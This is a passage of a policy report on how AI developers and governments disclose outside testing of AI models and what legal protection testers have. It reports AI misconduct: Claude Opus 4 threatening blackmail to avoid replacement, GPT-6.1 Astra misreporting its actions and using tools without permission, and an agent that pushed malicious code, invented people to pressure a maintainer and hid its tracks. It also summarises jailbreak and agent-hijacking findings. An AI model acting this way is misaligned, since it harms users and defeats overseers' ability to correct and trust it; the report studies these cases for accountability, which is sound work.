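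The new wording is more helpful to a developer because it includes a remedy, but it is also easier to satisfy. Anthropic investigated and retrained the model, so it could have claimed to have followed the reworded advice, even though Apollo later found no overall improvement in one of its two settings. Advice of this kind needs a second test to show whether the remedy worked.

### What Anthropic controlled

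Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the warning because, as Lovely points out, the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced AI models at the time. Anthropic could have written instead that outside testing had helped it improve the model, which would have been true but much less informative. It also published unflattering results about the final version. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when its replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only choices were blackmail or accepting its replacement.

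But Anthropic chose when the public would learn of Apollo's advice. Readers saw it only when the model came out, too late to ask for another test before the release, and they saw it next to Anthropic's explanation. Apollo's fuller account came later. Apollo published its comparison of the two versions with Anthropic's permission. Without that permission, it might have had to keep the snapshot's results confidential, as OpenAI's published terms would require.

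The advice was also fairly safe to disclose because Anthropic could say that it had fixed the snapshot's worst problem. If Apollo had advised against deploying the final model, Anthropic would have had to delay the release, publicly overrule its own evaluator or keep the advice secret. Anthropic never faced this choice because it didn't ask Apollo to test that version before release. Nothing suggests that it was trying to avoid the choice, but we can't tell from this case what it would have done.

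Apollo had also advised against using the snapshot internally. In its response to Apollo's findings, Anthropic did not say whether its staff had used the snapshot for ordinary work, or whether they stopped after the warning. Outsiders could not find out, because using a snapshot only inside a company leaves no public record.

### How other developers report outside tests

Many developers disclose much less about their outside testers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they could make public. It found that AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed which outside parties they hired to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not.

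Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results on ability attract customers, while published risks may help people sue the company if the model harms them.

Even the five companies that disclosed their outside evaluators did not necessarily name them all. A company could earn this point by giving statistics on the parties it had hired, according to the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The notes' example of a good answer lists two non-profits, five independent contractors and 20 researchers, without naming any of them.

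The Index applied a stricter test to pre-release evaluations. To pass, a company generally had to name its outside testers, describe the terms they worked under and disclose any payments. OpenAI failed for its o3 model because, although it had named its testers, Stanford CRFM found nothing in its disclosure about terms or payments.

OpenAI described its payments and publication terms in its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Both affect how far readers can trust the findings, but someone who read only the system card would have missed them.

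Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said in the same survey that it had commissioned outside testing but preferred not to name the testers. It also wrote that it "intended" to share its model with them, so it is unclear whether the testing had taken place. xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing before release.

In its other answers, Zhipu said outside evaluators had more than three weeks with its model and no limits on usage. It said some could publish after the release without its approval, and that it had promised to publish an independent report in full. But it also ticked the option for publishing reports after possible redactions. Both could be true if its terms differed between evaluators, but outsiders cannot check this without the evaluators' names.

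Zhipu gave no reason in its answer for withholding the tester's name. A developer may have good reasons to do so. For instance, a tester working on biological weapons might become a target for people who want its methods. But a general description of the tester and its findings would have revealed little dangerous information.

### Names and words in system cards

A developer may name an outside tester but still describe the tester's findings in its own words. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic quoted Apollo's summary and put its own comments below, so readers can tell the two apart. Elsewhere in the card, it reported that "several" outside red-teamers had found the model different in kind from any they had tested before, but it did not name or quote them.

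In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, readers could not separate METR's words from any edits by Anthropic.

OpenAI gave Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute their own sections in the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026, which makes their work easy to find. But in its 2025 survey answers, OpenAI said that it usually agreed on excerpts with the evaluator and had the final say over what went into its system cards. In other cases it wrote the summary itself and showed it to the evaluator before release. An evaluator could therefore object to a misleading summary but could not require a correction in the card.

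Wan and colleagues, who assessed Gemini 2.5, report that Google has described giving models to "trusted testers" before releasing them to the public, but did not disclose whom it had contracted to evaluate risks. Google may have disclosed more about later models.

Separate reports let readers compare the developer's account with another one. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November 2026, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Two weeks later, Britain's AI Security Institute published its own results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In its tests, both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weaknesses. The institute said it had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same results.

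### A tester that got to check the fix

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Anthropic could have arranged something similar with Apollo.

SecureBio's most important finding concerned a version without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Earlier models had often refused such requests even with the filters off, but this one rarely refused when asked for help evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material.

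SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Its public report of 2 December describes the weakness and the successful retest, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's word that it fixed the fault.

SecureBio's case was easier than Apollo's. A tester can count refusals quickly, but deciding whether a model is scheming requires interpreting its behaviour over many steps. The versions with full safeguards had also refused throughout, so OpenAI could let SecureBio describe the weakness without admitting that the public had been exposed to it. Still, Apollo already had a set of tests and a score for the snapshot, which is most of what a second test requires.

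### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October, because of its own staff's concerns. Zeff (2026) broke the news on 28 September in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. But it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI was giving up a product that customers would probably have wanted.

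OpenAI issued a statement the same day, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It is unclear whether the company took the story to the *Journal* or confirmed what the reporter already knew. Jain's interview shows OpenAI was at least willing to explain the decision.

The company also had reasons to want the attention. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and holding back a flawed model made the company look responsible. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected sceptics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors had been reacting badly to news of safety problems. The decision also came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, an awkward time to be without a new model.

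None of these accounts mentions an outside tester. Zeff attributes the concerns to researchers who raised them during internal testing, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Outsiders may still have tried the model, since OpenAI often gives evaluators early checkpoints. If they did, OpenAI's published terms would have barred them from describing their findings without its approval, because the company never released that version. Their results would not normally appear in a system card either, since developers usually publish one when they release a model.

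That day, Britain's AI Security Institute published its own report on simulated attacks by a different model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already described the attacks in its system card. The institute found that the model made unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI kept it on the market.

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra to be worse than GPT-6 Astra on the two problems Jain described. Outsiders could not check this because they had only OpenAI's description of GPT-6.1 Astra, although they could test GPT-6 Astra themselves and read the institute's report. Jackson thought the decision was probably right but objected that OpenAI had made it alone. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so outside testers may still have to find out whether it has removed the faults.

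## Government-run testing and the red-teaming report that was never published

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public had only the company's account of what was wrong with it. A government tester could in principle provide a second account, but governments have their own reasons to withhold findings. In October 2024, a US agency helped organise a test of four companies' AI systems. The testers wrote a report, which the government did not publish.

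The agency was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. It worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that recruits members of the public to test AI. They ran an online pilot open to almost anyone, then a smaller exercise at a conference. NIST later published a detailed report on the pilot.

### The online pilot

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the pilot, which ran in September and October 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel guide invent facts and a television guide reveal spoilers.

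These mild failures stood in for worse ones. NIST (2025) explained that a spoiler, for example, represented anything a system should not reveal, such as personal data or dangerous instructions. NIST counted a safeguard as broken if the system either released forbidden content or withheld permitted content, so a system could not pass by refusing everything. The testers recorded how many attacks they tried and how many worked, and annotators then judged the conversations.

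The judging was difficult even with spoilers and recipes. In their uncalibrated answers, which also covered tests with fixed prompts and ordinary users, the annotators found a broken safeguard 185 times and an intact one 445 times, and could not decide 111 times.

NIST did not tell readers which products had failed. In their report, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues count seven applications from five organisations, but they label the ones in their example results A, B and C. Application C, a meal planner, scored 6.3 out of 10, where higher scores mean more risk. Someone with a nut allergy could not tell from the report whether Application C was the meal planner on their phone. But NIST had not designed the programme for oversight or certification, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*, and some companies might not have volunteered if NIST had planned to name them.

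### The exercise at CAMLIS

The 30 best scorers from the pilot received invitations to the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia, from 24 to 26 October. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED, reports that about 40 researchers took part. The higher figure may include organisers or company staff.

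The companies had volunteered, and the organisers chose among the applicants. In August, Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) had published Humane Intelligence's call for workplace software to test. The testers attacked Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco. According to Kennedy and colleagues, these were production models, so the testing was not pre-release.

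The testers split into two teams and tried to make each system misbehave in ways covered by six risk categories from NIST's own guide to the dangers of generative AI. They also had to judge whether the guide was useful for red-teaming.

The testers found 139 ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. The testers also found some of NIST's categories too vague to be useful. One tester, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that ordinary language was often enough to get past the safeguards, without any technical attack.

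Kennedy and colleagues do not explain how the teams scored their attempts, and the rules that NIST published for the pilot may not have applied at the conference. The 139 methods could include many variations on one trick. Without the number of failed attempts or a breakdown by system, the total cannot show how often any product misbehaved. The Llama example is more informative because anyone with a copy of the model could check it.

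### Why the government did not publish

In September 2025 the same tester wrote in *unofficial publication* that the report "was never published". The tester adds that this was in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

Several people familiar with the matter had told WIRED much the same in August, saying that the government had withheld the findings to avoid conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and its parent department, Commerce, declined to comment.

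If these sources are right, officials could have withheld the report themselves because they expected the new administration to disapprove, even if nobody in that administration had read or banned it. Similarly, a company with early access may keep a complaint private without any threat from the developer.

One anonymous tester suspected that the report was withheld because of political hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another possible explanation is that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction. Officials may also have worried about giving attackers 139 working methods, or the companies may have wanted time to fix the flaws. Either of these last two concerns would be a good reason to remove details or delay the report for a few months, but NIST has not publicly offered either. NIST also had a small interest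 in not publishing the report if it repeated the testers' complaints about the agency's guide.

In its AI plan of July 2025, the new administration called for red-teaming exercises like the one at CAMLIS, but also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. That November, NIST published its report on the pilot, a red-teaming study that concerned spoilers and Fourth of July hamburgers and did not link companies to their results.

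### What the testers published themselves

Kennedy and colleagues presented their account at CAMLIS in October 2025, a year after the exercise. They described how they had chosen the testers and what the teams had to do, and said the results were scientifically significant. But the written paper does not list the 139 methods or identify the four companies. It also refers to an "undisclosed" government partner, although Axios had reported NIST's involvement 14 months earlier. That partner may have been a different agency, since the tester who wrote *Red Teaming 2* also met officials from the White House and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

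The most specific findings reached the public through WIRED about ten months after the exercise. By then Meta had released Llama 4. The four companies had probably known much earlier, because their representatives were at the event, but other businesses that had built products on Llama had no warning.

The public still does not know who decided against publication, whether that person gave a reason in writing, or whether the companies fixed the faults. It also does not know what the testers had agreed to keep confidential, though they did talk to a journalist.

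### What the British institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes much more about the systems it tests. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", but the agreements do not appear to be public, so its freedom to publish has to be inferred from what it has published. It names models and has reported findings that their developers would hardly have chosen to publicise, including the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5 and the unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra. Its publications do not show whether a developer can ask for changes or has ever blocked a report.

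AISI's reports are especially useful when the public cannot use a model, as with Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave outsiders independent evidence that the model was better at hacking than earlier models, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. A developer may not mind a warning that its model is dangerously capable, since the warning also advertises the model's capability.

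The timing of publication also suits developers. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview only after Anthropic had announced the model, and on GPT-6.2 Astra only after its release, so the public learned of the results too late to object.

AISI was partly responsible for a failure in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had given AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had instead offered malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left accounts and instructions online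 that later agents found and used.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, which came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Few developers would want a government to publish such a comparison. The comparison is rough, though, because agents could reuse what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

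AISI also admitted several mistakes. It had deliberately allowed internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the exercise as it ran. It stopped everything within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. In some runs, badly written instructions had led the agent to treat the task as impossible without breaking the rules.

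This is an unusually frank account for a public body, though AISI would have had trouble hiding the incident because GitHub, the maintainer, Anthropic and OpenAI all knew at least part of it. AISI also had reasons to present the behaviour as something new in AI and not just as a badly supervised test. It planned to have METR carry out an independent review, which could help readers judge how much AISI was to blame.

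### What the American centre publishes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. New agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unavailable to the public. Companies often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements and keeping the government informed.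 Its announcement contains no results and does not explain what CAISI may publish. If a company had abandoned one of those unreleased models because of what CAISI found, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

CAISI does sometimes name models. It found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were easier to hijack than leading American models. An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. CAISI got DeepSeek's models to send phishing emails, run malicious software and hand over users' login details.

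CAISI was less specific about a public competition hosted by the security firm Gray Swan. CAISI analysed the data with Gray Swan, AISI and several AI companies. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI's post on the results, reports that every model was hijacked at least once and some far more often than others. It argues that such comparisons could help customers choose between models, but does not name any of the 13.

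Part of the explanation may be that CAISI names foreign models and protects American ones, since one of its tasks is to track international competition in AI. But DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could test them without signing an agreement or keeping a company's secrets. The red-teaming competition was also a joint project with some of the developers.

CAISI could have named the models without publishing any attacks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators identify the exact system they tested and disclose their relationship with its developer. They can share sensitive material with governments and other trusted bodies, and give the developer the details it needs to fix the fault.

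### Early access under the 2026 executive order

Since June 2026, the most important US arrangements for early access have involved security agencies as well as CAISI. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to create a classified method for measuring how well models can hack. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

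The government may get a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). That could give it ten times as long as Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra.

Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in the order (full text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order also disclaims any authority to require companies to get a licence before releasing a model.

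In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The government has also tried to restrict access to powerful models through export controls, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Although the Center for American Progress is an advocacy group, the restricted release of GPT-5.6 supports its argument.

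CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had completed the framework in August and kept it from the public. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details of the process were confidential. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

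The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it: which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI the month before, and while the framework is secret, outsiders cannot rule out that it played some part in that decision.

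The government has good reason to classify some of this work, since a detailed test of whether a model can break into power stations could help someone who wants to do it. But that does not justify hiding which companies take part or how the government decides which models to test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends that any threshold, even a classified one, come with incident reporting and checks for later training that changes what a model can do. Without such checks, a developer could change a model significantly after the government tested it and still truthfully announce that the government had tested it.

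### Independence from developers and from politicians

Because AISI is publicly funded, it could lose access to every Anthropic model and still pay its staff. It can also warn other parts of government that have the power to act.

Both institutes still depend on developers' cooperation, though bills before Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The US government's power over GPT-5.6 came from political pressure, which works only when senior officials choose to apply it.

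Official secrecy can also be harder to lift than an NDA. OpenAI can let METR publish a finding covered by their contract, and has done so. If the NSA classifies a finding about an OpenAI model, neither the company nor the official who made the finding can release it on their own authority. And if the government holds back a model, citing a classified test, the public cannot tell whether the model was dangerous or the company was out of favour.

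CAISI has another conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department has made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. AISI may find it easier to publish unflattering results about American companies, since it is not responsible for promoting them. But it has less power over them, as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 showed.

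## What the law offers a tester who speaks out

Suppose a developer pays a biologist by the hour to red-team an unreleased model. The biologist, who has signed an NDA, finds that the model will guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and reports this to the developer. A month later the developer releases the model and announces that outside experts found no serious biological risk. The biologist tries the public version and finds that it gives the same guidance.

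Who the biologist can safely tell depends on where they work, who pays them, and whether the developer has broken a law or only done something dangerous. They would be wise to talk to a lawyer first, which US trade secret law expressly allows.

Most whistleblower laws protect employees from their own employers, and the campaign for AI whistleblower laws began with employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws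 did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Outside testers face the same problems, and the company most likely to punish them is usually not their employer.

### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It bars them from making or enforcing a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against an employee who reports one. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem, but the law does not mention journalists.

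SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The biologist does this kind of work but is a contractor. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the law doesn't cover contractors, although someone who worked full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. A red-teamer hired for a few weeks would have a weaker case, and an unpaid tester would have almost none. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

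The definition does not specify whose employee a person must be, so a lawyer might argue that it covers the staff of METR or Apollo. But the law requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, for example with a notice in the workplace, which suggests that legislators had the developers' own staff in mind. LawAI finds that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation, whether they report a danger or help a government investigation.

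SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The biologist's virus could qualify, but a chatbot that told thousands of stroke patients to go to bed would not, no matter how many of them died.

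The developer's announcement may be easier to challenge than the danger. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. For a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California's general whistleblower law protects any of the developer's employees who report such a statement to the authorities. The biologist could report the same statement to the attorney general with better evidence, but would have no protection if the developer then cancelled their contract.

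Even employees might find the protection weak. LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a company of this size. A private lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. Once a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Members of the public, including testers, can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review the public's. Most of the incidents in the definition involve harm that has already happened, so the biologist's finding would not yet count. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Such deception does not count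 if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out, which would exclude much of what Apollo looks for.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose a little about outside evaluators. They must explain in a published safety framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They do not have to name the evaluators, describe their contracts or let them check the summary. A developer that wrote "two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks" might satisfy the requirement about evaluators without revealing that one of them had advised against the release.

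A developer can redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must generally describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions. The developer does not have to create such a record for a model it never releases, because giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. OpenAI would not have had to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra even if a dozen evaluators had tried it.

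California passed two more laws on outside testing in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. They set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A certificate could make it harder for a developer to dismiss a tester, but it does not by itself release anyone from an NDA.

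### New York and other states

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first introduced, it would have protected whistleblowers and made large developers hire outside auditors to check their compliance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed both provisions. The law firm Davis Polk lists the missing whistleblower protections among the main differences from California's law. New York's law is stricter in other ways, such as giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

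New York's RAISE Act borrows from California's rules on outside evaluators, so readers will learn about as much from disclosures in either state. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

The biologist would still be better off working in New York, because the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. Significant harm to one person can be enough, so a contractor who reported the bad stroke advice to a public body could be protected too. Unpaid testers probably could not rely on it, because it is an employment law.

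Most states protect only people who report a violation of the law, though Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as an exception. No single federal statute fills the gap for private workers. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who, before an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems, had warned a government body that one might escape its test environment. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee.

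The staff of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, are in a different position because they are federal employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act already protects them from retaliation by their own agency if they disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it does not let them publish classified findings.

### Federal limits on secrecy

Two federal rules limit what a company can do with an NDA, and both apply to individuals whether or not the company employs them.

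A person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it out of public view. The statute, in govinfo's *Economic espionage*, grants this immunity to "an individual", so it covers a paid red-teamer, a METR employee or an unpaid artist.

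The biologist could use it to report the misleading announcement to California's attorney general or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with companies that deceive consumers. The FTC would have reason to listen. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents.

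But the immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. If the developer had released the model without saying anything about biological risk, the biologist would need to find another law the developer might have broken. The immunity also would not have covered Labenz's conversations in 2022, because neither his friends nor the OpenAI board member was a government official.

The immunity also protects against trade secret claims, but a developer could sue for breach of the NDA instead. Judges may refuse to enforce a contract against someone who confidentially reported a crime, but the biologist could not be sure of that in advance. The statute does not excuse a tester who got the information by breaking into files they had no right to see.

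Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. A company that does neither can still sue the person who signed, but it cannot recover punitive damages or its legal fees from them, so testers have a practical reason to reread their contracts.

Courts have had little experience with the rule. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes the first ruling to grant the immunity, in March 2018, almost two years after Congress created it. In that case, a dismissed manager had given company secrets to her lawyer under a court order. A red-teamer who acted on their own judgement, without such an order, would have a harder case.

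The other rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person may "impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing an NDA or threatening to. The rule exempts only certain agreements about lawyers and their clients.

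The SEC has enforced the rule to protect people other than employees. The National Law Review describes a settlement with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had hindered their clients from reporting violations. A red-teamer is at least as close to a developer as a client is to a broker, so the rule very probably covers red-teamers too.

It would apply if the developer had misled investors. For instance, the biologist could go to the SEC if the developer had raised money by falsely telling investors that outside experts had cleared the model. Privately owned companies can break the law this way too. If the developer had lied only to its customers, the connection with investors would be weaker, though a large enough scandal could affect the value of its shares.

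In July 2024, a letter on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers urged the SEC to enforce these rules against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers. The letter concerned employees, but the rules' wording would let a tester make a similar complaint.

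Under either rule, the biologist can give information to an official, and the developer can't lawfully use trade secret claims, or the NDA in the case of the SEC rule, to stop them. Neither rule gives the biologist a right to warn the public or requires the developer to hire them again.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who get information about a breach of EU law through their work. It expressly includes the self-employed, volunteers, unpaid trainees, and people working for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The biologist would qualify as self-employed and an evaluator's staff through their employer, while an unpaid red-teamer could plausibly claim to be a volunteer.

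The tester would need reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They could then report inside the company or go directly to the authorities. A person who reasonably believes a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking an NDA, and no contract can waive this right. The Directive bans blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for services. If the tester suffers a loss after reporting, the company has to prove it had another reason for its decision.

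The Directive also extends this protection to organisations connected with the whistleblower through work. A developer could not lawfully cancel a small evaluation company's contract because one of its researchers had gone to a regulator. But the developer could still choose a different evaluator the next year, and the first company might struggle to show why it was replaced.

The Directive can even protect a person who goes to a newspaper. They generally have to report to the authorities first and wait, usually three months, for appropriate action. They may skip this step if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities are likely to retaliate or do nothing. None of the US rules described above gives a tester comparable protection.

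Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has expressly covered reports of AI Act violations. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, to reduce "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A developer that ignored the biologist's warning might well have violated the Act. A broken voluntary promise would not be enough on its own, and the tester would have to find a duty in EU law that the developer had also violated.

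The Directive's protection works best for someone employed or contracted in Europe, because each member state has written it into its own law. A Californian who red-teams for a Californian company could tell the AI Office about a model sold in Europe, but would probably have trouble enforcing European rights against the company in California.

### The EU's Code of Practice

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter requires developers that sign to have independent external evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. The second exemption could matter because few organisations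 can do this work.

The Code is most useful to testers after a model's release. Signatories promise to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's chain of thought where these exist. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or by technical means, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats, and must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would make the danger materially worse.

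OpenAI's supplier terms, by contrast, set no deadline for approving a publication. But the Code's 30-day limit is in its rules on monitoring released models, so it does not clearly help a tester who wants to publish before launch, when a warning could do the most good. A tester would also have to rely mainly on the AI Office to enforce the limit, because it is a commitment by the developer and gives the tester no obvious right to sue. Separately, under the Code, signatories should not retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

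### What counts as appropriate access

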